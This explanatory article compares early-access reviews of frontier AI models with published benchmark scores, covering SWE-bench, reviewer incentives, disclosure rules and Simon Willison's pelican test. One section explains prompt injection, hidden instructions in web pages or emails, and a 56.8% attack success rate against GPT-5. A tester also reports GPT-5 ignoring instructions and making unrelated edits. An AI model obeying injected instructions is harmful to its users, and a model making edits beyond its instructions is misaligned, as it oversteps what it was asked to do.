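# Early-access reviews of frontier AI models compared with published benchmark scores

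## What early-access reviews and benchmark scores are

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, it usually publishes the model's test scores. At about the same time, a few outside writers and programmers who have already had access to the model for some days or weeks usually publish reviews of its abilities.

Early-access reviews and benchmark scores often disagree with each other or with what other users find later. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with strong scores and praise from early testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, it then disappointed many users, who posted its mistakes in simple maths and geography and wanted the older models back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, ranked Astra behind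 only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a broad index of tests in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people who had used Astra before its release complained of unproductive loops, unfinished assignments and confusing summaries.

An early-access review is a published account of a model by someone outside the company that developed it who used the model before general release. The GPT-5 users who complained in August 2025 got the model when everyone else did, so they were not early-access reviewers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Launch scores are the benchmark results that a developer publishes when it releases a model, and an outside rerun is a benchmark result that another organisation produces.

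### How a score comes about

GPT-5's best-known programming score at launch was 74.9% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the score in its opening lines and later compares it with the 69.1% scored by o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs to real software on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss shared code. A user who finds a fault in the software files an "issue" describing it. A programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and often adds unit tests, which are small automatic checks that fail on the old code and pass on the new. Those tests can also be used to grade a model's attempt at the same repair. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python, kept the ones that resolved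 an issue and changed the tests, ran the tests before and after each repair, and ended up with 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

Some of those tasks were nearly impossible, for instance because a test required the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct repair. OpenAI removed every task to which at least one of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of them. From the rest, it kept as many of the long tasks as it could and drew others at random until it had 500. Most of the 500 are still short jobs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners thought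 an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%.

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A SymPy function called kernS crashed when given the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable named "kern" before giving it a value. The issue includes the error message and the few lines of code that triggered the crash. A model receives that text and all of SymPy's code from before the repair, and has to find the fault and edit the files without seeing the tests. The new test for this task is essentially one line, which checks that kernS now returns 2\*x/(x-1) for the same expression.

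GPT-5's score of 74.9% covers 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23, whose known solutions did not reliably pass on its own machines. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored between about 71.5%, if it had failed all 23, and about 76%, if it had solved them all.

The next choice is what to test, because a product name like "GPT-5" covers several things. A snapshot is a particular trained version of a model. Developers often put a date in its name, as in "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", the GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI tested on SWE-bench Verified in 2024. A snapshot that testers use before a launch may differ from the one that customers get. Keverenge noted that an OpenAI employee said the company had changed Astra substantially in the last three or four days. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router, a component that decides which model answers a given request. The 74.9% is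 the score of the reasoning model in that group, which programmers could reach directly through OpenAI's API (the connection their software uses to send requests to a model).

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and its reasoning effort setting controls how much of this work it does. More effort takes more time and uses more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. GPT-5 had four levels in the API (minimal, low, medium and high). Medium was the default, but OpenAI reported the model's launch scores at high. The effect of the setting depends on the task. OpenAI reported that going above low added little when GPT-5 only had to find a simple fact in a long text, but added quite a few percentage points when it had to interpret scientific charts.

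A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text, so to fix a program it needs other software to show it the files, run its commands and return the results. This software is called a harness, or a "scaffold" by many researchers, and it also gives the model its tasks and tools and keeps its memory between steps. *SWE-bench Verified*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of other companies' models, describes a simple harness. The model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or changing a file, then sees the output and how many tokens it has left. It has no internet connection, and Epoch deletes the later history of each project so that the model cannot look up the human-written fix. A model that exceeds the budget of two million tokens, not counting text it has already processed, must submit its work as it stands.

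This step also includes the instructions given to the model. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt had not helped o3. The harness can matter far more than a short prompt. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in a 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A score on this type of benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together.

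A grader then decides whether each answer is right. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. SWE-bench Verified uses a program that applies the model's edit and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and must now pass. The second group passed all along and must still pass, which shows that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, with no partial credit and nothing extra for tidy code. For a test of whether a model keeps track of instructions through a long conversation, OpenAI used its own model o3-mini to grade GPT-5's answers. Artificial Analysis has people rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build, and turns the ratings into a score. Astra led that table with 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271.

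The last step is to average the results. On SWE-bench Verified, the score is the percentage of tasks solved, so a one-line fix counts as much as one that takes an afternoon. OpenAI's published figure of 74.9% is probably also an average over several runs, because a single run of 477 tasks could not produce it. Solving 357 tasks gives 74.8%, and solving 358 gives 75.1%. An index such as the one on which Astra came second combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

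A benchmark can suffer from contamination and saturation as it ages. Contamination means that its tasks or answers are in a model's training data, which is hard to rule out when, as here, the tasks come from public web pages. Saturation means that the top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, reports that the earlier model scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

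An outside rerun follows the same steps, but another organisation makes the choices. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses 484 tasks, while OpenAI used 477, and Epoch AI also sets its own prompt, tools and limits. Two organisations can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either making a mistake.

Developers also publish some of their results in the system card, a document that covers a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, with an emphasis on safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on launch day, has chapters on training data, on what the models could contribute to biological and chemical weapons or to cyberattacks, on whether they could speed up AI research, and on safeguards.

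### How a review comes about

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, had access to GPT-5 for two weeks before its release. His review, *GPT-5* (Willison, 2025), describes a process roughly similar to producing a benchmark score, though he made nearly all the decisions himself and wrote few of them down as rules.

An early-access review starts with the developer granting access. OpenAI decided to give Willison the model and chose when. Early-access reviewers work with whichever snapshot the developer provides, and they cannot repeat their work on the final version until everyone else has it too.

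In an early-access review, the reviewer chooses the tasks. Willison used GPT-5 as his everyday model, for whatever he needed. When he asked for a table of 20 language models sorted by price, GPT-5 got the order wrong until he told it to sort them with a program. He also asked it, as he asks every new model, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. He half-jokingly calls this his benchmark. The task is the same each time, but he judges the drawings by eye, without fixed scoring rules.

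A review's results also depend on the model's settings. Willison had GPT-5 draw its pelican at medium effort, the default, whereas OpenAI's launch scores came from high effort. When Astra came out, he posted its pelicans at several effort levels with the price of each. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives a price of about 12 cents for the drawing at "high" and about 89 cents for the one at "max". Reviewers also use different harnesses. One may type into ChatGPT, while another may set the model to work for hours in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming.

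In an early-access review, the reviewer grades the model. Willison judged GPT-5 favourably, based on whether it did what he wanted and whether he ever felt like trying the same request on a different model. Researchers call this vibe-testing, which means judging a model informally with one's own prompts and criteria. The reviewer decides which episodes to describe and how much each should count, then writes an opinion with some examples rather than calculating an average.

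Reviewers usually wait until the launch to publish. Willison's post appeared on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5 and its scores. Some reviews begin as feedback to the developer. According to Willison, the programmer Theo Browne's much-quoted criticism of Astra was a letter that Browne had sent to OpenAI before the release.

### Who tests, and how

Benchmark scores count results, while reviews describe experience. Developers and outsiders both produce both kinds of report, so comparing scores with reviews is not the same as comparing the company with independent testers. For example, the GPT-5 announcement described the developer's own experience with the model when it showed a web page for a coffee-roasting subscription that GPT-5 had made from a single prompt, among examples that OpenAI called "cherry-picked".

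| | Counted scores | Described experience |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | Launch scores, such as the 74.9% from OpenAI | Demonstrations, such as the coffee-roasting page |
| An outsider tests | Outside reruns, such as those of Epoch AI | Early-access reviews, such as that of Willison |

Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into this table, mostly because the person who tests a model is not always the one who publishes the result. The GPT-5 announcement quotes the head of Cursor, a company that makes programming software, who called it the smartest coding model his team had used. He was an outsider describing his experience, but OpenAI chose the quotation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Judgements of taste can also be expressed as numbers, as when OpenAI reported that its testers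 preferred GPT-5's web pages to o3's 70% of the time.

The table is useful mainly for seeing how two conflicting pieces of evidence differ. A launch score and an early-access review differ in both tester and method, so their disagreement alone cannot show which difference matters. The Astra case allows a cleaner comparison because Artificial Analysis is also an outsider. Its high ranking and the testers' complaints both belong in the bottom row, so their disagreement cannot be explained simply by a company scoring its own model generously. In the GPT-5 case, the early testers and the disappointed users belong in the same cell because both were outsiders describing their own experience, so neither the use of numbers nor employment at OpenAI can explain why they disagreed.

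## Who gets early access and on what terms

Unlike the users who later complained about GPT-5, its early testers were chosen by OpenAI and used the model under conditions the company set. Such conditions can make an honest reviewer more favourable, though one or two can have the opposite effect.

### The GPT-5 preview event

In late July 2025, OpenAI invited Willison and four other developers, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn "swyx" Wang, to a "preview event" at its headquarters (Willison, 2025). Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a release that let the company use video of him. OpenAI gave the developers early access to the models and paid them for a couple of hours of experimenting while a professional camera crew filmed them. The film was on YouTube by launch day.

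OpenAI paid Willison for the time he spent being filmed, not for a review. In *About me*, he lists his sources of income and calls this the one exception to his record of taking no payments from companies that make language models. He does not give the sum. He says OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote afterwards, except that he keep to the embargo by not publishing before an agreed time.

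Non-cash benefits are much more common. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all invite Willison to previews, which often come with free API credits and invitations to events. Willison's running list of disclosures includes a flight, a hotel and some dinners that Microsoft paid for when it showed him a programming tool in Seattle, and a desktop computer that Nvidia sent him to review.

### How the terms can bend a review

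The choice of guests probably matters more than the money. Five software developers will mostly test a model on software, which was GPT-5's strong point. In *GPT-5 Hands-On*, two of the five, swyx and ben, called it the best coding model in the world and guessed that most non-developers would not appreciate it for a few months. Five novelists would have tried other things and might well have been less impressed. Some of the guests also ran businesses that benefit from better models. Browne heads a chatbot company, T3 Chat, and on the day Hylak's review came out, his company, Raindrop, began giving customers an agent built on GPT-5.

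A couple of hours' pay seems unlikely to change a professional programmer's opinion, but taking part in the launch might. After GPT-5 came out, some people called Browne a shill for having praised it, and he denied that the event had influenced him. Birchtree's blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson* accepts that he was sincere but argues that being part of a company's marketing makes people who already like a product like it more. The blogger admits to the same weakness, recalling being far more excited while recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than on an ordinary call. This evidence is anecdotal, and Browne's own explanation was that the released model differed from the one he had tested.

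Free usage mostly distorts judgements of value. A reviewer with free credits has little reason to care how much more Willison's Astra pelicans cost at higher effort. Free credits also let reviewers rerun a prompt without paying for it. Hylak often has a model answer the same short question three to five times to see how much the answers vary. That is good testing practice, but a paying customer may stop at the first answer.

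Under an embargo, reviews appear before readers have had a chance to try the model, and reviewers cannot check their impressions against the public's. But the embargo lets a reviewer spend two weeks with a model without fear that a rival will publish first, whereas a reviewer who starts on launch day has to rush.

The hope of being invited again is harder to observe because nobody has to mention it. The limited evidence suggests that criticism does not automatically end access. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* notes that Browne changed his opinion of GPT-5 after its release, yet OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-5.6 and Astra in 2026. But a tester OpenAI had quietly dropped would be hard to spot, and a company has more reason to keep a critic with a large audience than an obscure one.

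Many reviewers also advise the developer. Matt Shumer, an investor who often tests new models, wrote in his review of GPT-5 that it sometimes ignored his instructions and made unrelated edits. He classed this among the model's "nuances and annoyances" and hoped that OpenAI would fix it in a new snapshot. A tester who expects a fix has some reason to treat a fault as minor. Advising the developer can also make a published account harsher, since a letter to the developer, like Browne's about Astra, tends to focus on what needs fixing.

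### Testers who write nothing

Readers see only the reviews that testers choose to publish. Suppose 40 people get early access and half of them like the model. If 15 of the 20 who like it publish reviews and only 5 of the other 20 do, readers will see three favourable reviews for every unfavourable one, even though the group was evenly split and everyone was honest. Testers may not publish because they are reluctant to criticise the company that gave them access, or because they are busy. Shumer, for example, declined to write a full review of Astra.

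Unless readers know how many people had early access to a model and why some of them published nothing, they can't tell whether the missing reviews would have been more or less favourable than the published ones. Research on online shopping has found both patterns. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analysed an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. The offer went to guests who had not written a review about eight or nine days after checkout, while a comparison group got only a reminder. The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review by 53% and lowered the average rating, so the guests who would otherwise have stayed silent were less satisfied than the rest. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) found the reverse at four online retailers, where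 buyers who wrote because an email had asked them to gave ratings up to half a star higher, on average, than people who wrote unprompted.

When early testers stay silent, employees' posts can take the place of their reviews. In July 2026, days before GPT-5.6's public release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* reported that many of the most enthusiastic reviews had come from OpenAI's own staff and that independent review was limited. Readers on a social network can easily mistake such posts for early-access reviews. Outsiders were scarce partly because the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access while the government assessed the model's hacking abilities. The outsiders Axios quoted were more divided. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, called GPT-5.6 the best model he had ever used, while Shumer found Anthropic's Fable 5 "quite a bit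 better" on almost every task he tried.

### What free products do to ratings elsewhere

The best measurements of how rewards change reviews come from online shopping. Until October 2016, Amazon let sellers give people free or discounted products in return for reviews, if the reviewers disclosed it. *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2023) draws on about 654,000 reviews of 5,273 products from that period. Reviews with a disclosure averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 4.08 for reviews by verified buyers. Among reviews of the same product, the gap was 0.48 stars after adjusting for the reviewer's experience and the timing of the review.

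That figure mixes two effects. Sellers may choose people who are easily pleased, and the same person may rate a product higher when it is a gift. To isolate the second effect, the researchers studied 620 of Amazon's top-ranked reviewers who had written reviews both with and without an incentive from the seller. The same person gave 0.17 stars more when there was an incentive. The two figures come from different samples, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of selection, but they suggest that selection accounts for a good part of the gap. Reviewers the team interviewed also said that sellers approached people whose earlier incentivised reviews had been positive.

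The inflation was larger for worse products. Cabral and Li (2012) report a similar pattern in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*. In their eBay experiments, rewarding buyers for leaving feedback made them less likely to leave negative feedback after slow shipping. If early access works the same way, it will inflate reviews most when a model is disappointing, which is when readers most need a warning.

However, a free product does not always inflate ratings. Amazon also runs a programme called Vine, in which sellers supply the products but Amazon invites the reviewers, who stay anonymous to the seller. Across 432 products, Park and colleagues found no significant difference between Vine ratings and those of verified buyers. *Online Reviews Generated Through Product Testing* (Garnefeld, Krah and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 200,000 reviews by product testers and also found that free products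 do not necessarily raise ratings. It found a benefit only in some circumstances, such as with higher-priced products.

Experience with free products can also raise ratings for a reason other than gratitude. Pu, Kwark and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Reduction or Reciprocity?*, found that after people joined Vine, their ratings of products they had bought themselves rose by 0.093 stars, but only in categories where samples were available. This was probably because trying the samples had helped them choose better products. Early testers learn in a similar way. Shumer discovered that repeating his key instructions at the top of a prompt stopped GPT-5 from ignoring them. A new user would have had the same problem without knowing how to fix it.

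These effect sizes can't be applied to reviews of AI models. A half-star difference in a product rating has no equivalent in a 2,000-word essay about a model. Most of the Amazon reviewers also wrote only one review in the data, whereas Willison and Browne write under their own names for readers who will remember a wrong judgment. But who picks the reviewers does seem to matter for AI models too. OpenAI both made GPT-5 and chose the guests for its preview event, so the arrangement was closer to the old seller deals than to Vine.

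### What US rules require

In the United States, the main guidance on disclosure is the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which interpret a general legal ban on deceptive business practices. The guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give their opinion, unless the audience would expect that connection. The Commission's examples include payment, free products and "early access to a product", even when the company has not asked for an endorsement in return.

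A disclosure has to be hard to miss. It is not enough to put it only on the endorser's profile page or behind a link. It must also cover what matters. A reviewer who mentions getting a free 99-cent app, but not the $50 that came with it, has disclosed too little.

It is less clear which early-access reviews count as endorsements. In one of the Federal Trade Commission's examples, a film critic's review becomes an endorsement only when the film's producer quotes it in an advertisement. By that reasoning, OpenAI's film of the five developers is more clearly an endorsement than Willison's article, which the company neither paid for nor edited. He mentioned his preview access in the article's first sentence and linked to his disclosures, which include the payment. In a separate post that day, he said directly that he had been paid for his time. If the article did count as an endorsement, a strict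 reader of the guidance might want the article itself to mention the payment.

Employees who praise their company's product are supposed to disclose where they work. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, allows courts to fine businesses that knowingly use undisclosed reviews by insiders. It also forbids businesses from rewarding customers on condition that their reviews are positive. According to *What the FTC's Final Rule means for insider reviews*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, this rule exempts social media posts that employees write unprompted. A spontaneous post by an OpenAI engineer about GPT-5.6 would therefore probably not lead to a fine, though the older guidance would still call for a disclosure. A few words can be enough, such as calling the product "my company's", an example given by Federal Trade Commission staff.

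### In defence of invited reviewers

Early access has not stopped reviewers from publishing criticism. In the same article that called GPT-5 the closest thing yet to human-level general intelligence, swyx and ben judged it a worse writer than GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. Browne's criticism of Astra was harsher. Reviewers also have their own reasons to be candid. Willison (2025) described his credibility as one of his most valuable assets when he began listing his disclosures. Harsh reviews can also attract attention online, and Willison, who earns some money from Twitter's revenue-sharing programme, writes that he tries not to let it tempt him into posting engagement bait.

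Evidence from Amazon weakens another defence, that readers who know the terms can allow for them. After Amazon banned seller-incentivised reviews, it removed the old ones gradually, so Park and colleagues could compare products that had lost some with products that had not yet lost any. Losing these reviews worsened a product's sales rank by about 9% and cut the number of one-star reviews from verified buyers by about 4%. Shoppers had evidently trusted the inflated ratings despite the disclosures, and some had regretted relying on them. Readers of a long review by a writer they know may do better than shoppers skimming star ratings, though this is a guess.

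Defenders can also point out that the developer has a much larger stake in its launch scores than any invited reviewer has in a review. OpenAI sells GPT-5, and it chose the high effort setting for the scores it published. That is a fair reason not to dismiss reviewers as compromised while accepting the company's numbers without question, but it doesn't make the reviews more accurate. Epoch AI can run SWE-bench Verified itself to check whether OpenAI's score was reasonable, but nobody can repeat Willison's two weeks with the preview.

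## How one reviewer reached a verdict: Simon Willison on GPT-5

Nobody can repeat Willison's two weeks with GPT-5, but his review gives enough detail to check how well his conclusions follow from what he did. He mostly used the full model rather than the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and it became his favourite. On 7 August 2025 he wrote that it was "just good at stuff". He said it often impressed him but did not feel like a dramatic leap beyond other language models. He also said it rarely made mistakes, but he did not count the mistakes or the tasks he tried.

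### The verdict beside the launch scores

The launch score closest to Willison's everyday work is GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The model failed a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, while Willison found that it rarely made mistakes. These findings are compatible because the benchmark and Willison's use tested different things. On the benchmark, GPT-5 had to repair software it had not chosen, with nobody to correct it along the way. Willison picked his own tasks, with long experience of what language models do well. If the first answer was wrong, he could send another prompt, whereas the benchmark would have counted it as a failure.

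His other claim, that GPT-5 was no dramatic leap, agrees with the score. OpenAI's older o3 had reached 69.1%. If Willison had given each model 100 tasks of that difficulty, he could have expected about 25 failures from GPT-5 and 31 from o3, and luck in which tasks came up could easily have hidden the difference. He also made few direct comparisons, because he had never wanted to rerun a prompt on another model, which he cited as a sign of GPT-5's quality.

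OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Willison's review does not cover competition mathematics, so it neither supports nor contradicts that score. The closest example in the review is GPT-5's failure to put prices in order.

### The price table

Willison's table of 20 models had 21 rows because one model had two prices. GPT-5 listed Amazon's Nova Micro as more expensive than GPT-5 nano, but Nova Micro was cheaper for both input ($0.035 per million tokens against $0.05) and output ($0.14 against $0.40), so the order was wrong under any interpretation of the request. Sorting the table in Python fixed the problem.

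A model can solve hard mathematics problems and still sort a table incorrectly. When it writes a table directly, it produces the rows one after another and cannot go back to move one. If it placed each row correctly 99% of the time, it would still get about one 21-row table in five wrong. GPT-5 could easily write a program that compares the numbers exactly, and its mistake was not doing so until Willison told it to. That is useful for users to know, and a mathematics score would not reveal it. However, one bad table cannot show how often the problem occurs.

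### No hallucinations spotted

OpenAI reported large reductions in hallucinations, and Willison wrote that he had not yet spotted a hallucination himself. After some readers objected, he added an update explaining that by "hallucination" he meant a confident false statement about the real world, such as naming the wrong winner of a sporting event. He stressed that models make other kinds of mistakes all the time. He also agreed with a reader that his habits as an experienced user probably protected him, because he avoids prompts that tend to produce hallucinations, such as asking a model without web search for web addresses or academic citations.

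OpenAI deliberately exposed GPT-5's reasoning model to situations that Willison avoided. According to the system card passages he quotes, the company gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. It also disabled tools such as web browsing to recreate the conditions in which earlier models had made things up. Willison's clean record is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 behaves in those situations, or when a beginner asks it for citations.

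Willison's remark that he noticed no hallucinations from GPT-5 does not show that it was an improvement, because he had not recently noticed any from o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4 either. He also does not say how many facts he checked, which affects how much can be concluded about the error rate. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in 300 checked statements rules out error rates above about 1%, while finding none in 30 rules out only rates above about 10%. His remark does support the narrower claim that a careful expert could use GPT-5 for two weeks without noticing a false fact.

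### The 56.8% attack success rate

Willison's comments on prompt injection drew on the system card, so he could have made them without early access. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. According to a chart in the system card, attackers given up to ten tries succeeded against GPT-5's reasoning model 56.8% of the time.

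Willison called this a big improvement on the other models in the chart, most of which were above 70%. But more than half of the attacks still got through, which he called a strong sign that the problem remained unsolved. He warned developers not to assume that better models had made their applications safe. Both readings are right, since GPT-5 can be better than other models and still be too risky for some applications.

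The size of the improvement is less clear than Willison suggested. He wrote that every model except GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 was at 70% or more, but the chart shows o3 at 62.7%, only about six points worse than GPT-5. Judging by the bar heights, a single attempt succeeded roughly 13% of the time against o3 and 6% against GPT-5. So one attack was about half as likely to succeed against GPT-5, but repeated attacks were only slightly less likely to. Even if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of working, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 46% of the time.

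### The pelican test

The price table came up during ordinary work, but Willison set the pelican drawing to compare GPT-5 with other models. He always uses the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file is a list of shapes and coordinates, so the model has to work out where the wheels, legs and pedals go without seeing the picture.

Willison began asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in October 2024. The test started as a joke about how absurdly hard it is to compare models, but he came to rely on it more as he lost patience with the alternatives. In his conference talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he counted 30 significant model releases in six months and described a growing dissatisfaction with benchmark numbers and leaderboards. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), he explained that he chose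 the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, pelicans can't ride bicycles, and no developer would train a model for such a ridiculous task.

GPT-5 drew a correctly shaped bicycle with spokes, and a pelican whose legs reached the pedals. GPT-5 mini gave its pelican two necks, and GPT-5 nano's bicycle was two circles and some stray lines. The drawings got worse as the models got cheaper. Three months later, Willison wrote in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) that GPT-5's drawing was still his favourite.

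Willison thought that for about the first year, the quality of a model's pelican drawing matched its general usefulness surprisingly well. That changed in April 2026, when a 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026), he very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful. By July, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026), he considered the connection "mostly severed" and told readers not to compare models this way. His main objection was that a drawing does not test whether a model can keep using tools reliably through a long conversation, the ability he now cares about most.

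The test also fails to distinguish between weak models. *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (Willison, 2026), a collection from his blog, includes an experiment with 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, ranging from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes. Willison found no relation between size and quality because all the drawings were terrible.

Willison still finds the pelicans useful for comparing models from one developer, or one model at different levels of reasoning effort. *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026) reports that the drawing cost about 10 cents at low effort and $3.30 at maximum effort, which took nearly 14 minutes. The maximum-effort drawing was the best pelican he had seen from an Anthropic model.

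### When developers know about the test

The pelican test became famous, and readers kept asking Willison whether developers were training for it. He argued in 2025 that he would catch any who did, because he would ask a model that drew an excellent pelican to draw other animals and vehicles, and those drawings would be noticeably worse. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that the company optimised its models for SVG art. Google clearly took an interest in the test, and in February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car.

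Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested the suspicion more systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and ran each one three times on models from seven developers, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

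Castillo also checked whether any developer's model did better on the famous prompt than expected, given the quality of its other drawings and the difficulty of the subject. None did to a statistically significant degree. The largest boost, 0.35 points for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, could easily have been chance.

The study suggests that blatant cheating is unlikely but does not rule out subtler kinds. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The check for difficulty compared each developer with the average of the seven, so it would miss any boost they all shared. It also could not detect a developer that trained its model on SVG drawing in general. Such training would be legitimate, but it could weaken the link between a model's pelican drawings and its other abilities as much as cheating would. Willison (2026) praised the study and called his own benchmark "deeply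 unscientific".

He has also tried new prompts. To check the surprising Qwen result, he used one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and Qwen won again. A reader suggested an opossum on an e-scooter. *161 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* (Willison, 2026), a later version of the blog collection, adds an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars and a three-dimensional pelican for the web browser.

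His newest prompt, from November 2026, is much harder. It asks for a 3D animation, built with real map data, in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. Willison judged GPT-6.2 Astra's attempt worse than those of Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon because it did not turn Yonkers into a convincing robot. This prompt requires planning and tool use as well as drawing, so it is closer to the work he cares about. But he ran Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Carbon in Google's Antigravity, so the result reflects the harnesses as well as the models.

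### Other early reviewers of GPT-5

Other early testers were more excited than Willison. Ben Hylak, one of the five developers at OpenAI's preview event, gave GPT-5 a conflict between software packages in his company's code that o3 and Claude Opus 4 had failed to resolve. GPT-5 resolved it on the first attempt. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, emphasised how much it did from vague instructions. He asked for a program to design brutalist buildings, then kept telling GPT-5 to make it better, and it kept adding features. The economist Tyler Cowen called his post "a short and enthusiastic review" and found GPT-5 much better than o3 on the subjects that interested him.

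Their choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference. Hylak started from a problem that older models had failed to solve, so GPT-5 had room to show a large improvement. Willison mostly wanted things that o3 and Claude 4 could already do, and a better model can't improve much on an answer that was already good enough. Task choice doesn't explain Cowen's verdict as easily, since he asked ordinary questions about economics and history and still saw a large improvement over o3.

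Willison's opinion of GPT-5 rose in at least one respect. A month after his review, in his series of posts on the model, he called the reasoning version in ChatGPT "shockingly good at search", a strength his launch-day verdict had not mentioned.

### Later reviews with and without early access

Willison had preview access to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, but he assessed it in only a few lines. *GPT 5.5, ChatGPT Images 2.0, Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) calls the model fast, effective and highly capable. Willison admitted that he found it hard to explain what was good about it, other than that it built exactly what he asked for. He pointed readers to a more detailed review by Mollick, who found GPT-5.5 excellent at some things and weak at others in ways that were hard to predict.

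Most of Willison's specific evidence about GPT-5.5 came from its drawings of pelicans. At the default effort, the model used 39 reasoning tokens and drew a worse pelican than he had seen from its predecessor, GPT-5.4. At the "xhigh" setting, it used 9,322 tokens, took almost four minutes and drew a much better one. The model was not yet available through OpenAI's usual API, so he needed a plugin to run the test. He had Anthropic's Claude Code write it rather than the GPT-5.5 preview.

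Willison had no early access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. He used it for about five and a half hours that day and then published a much fuller account, *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). He called the model "something of a beast", slow and expensive but able to do almost everything he tried. When he asked it and Claude Opus 4.8 to list his software projects without searching the web, Fable listed many more. Fable also adapted a tool he had released the week before so that the tool could run the full Python language.

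The largest job was a feature that let one of his programs pause and ask the user for approval. Fable built it, found four improvements for the underlying software, and wrote most of a new release. Willison thought the result looked like several days' work. His use that day would have cost $110.42 at list prices, about 90% of it for a single session, but his $100 monthly subscription covered it. The review therefore covers one long project in detail and nearly everything else only briefly. Two days later he published a follow-up, *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026), whose title describes a habit he had not singled out in his first verdict.

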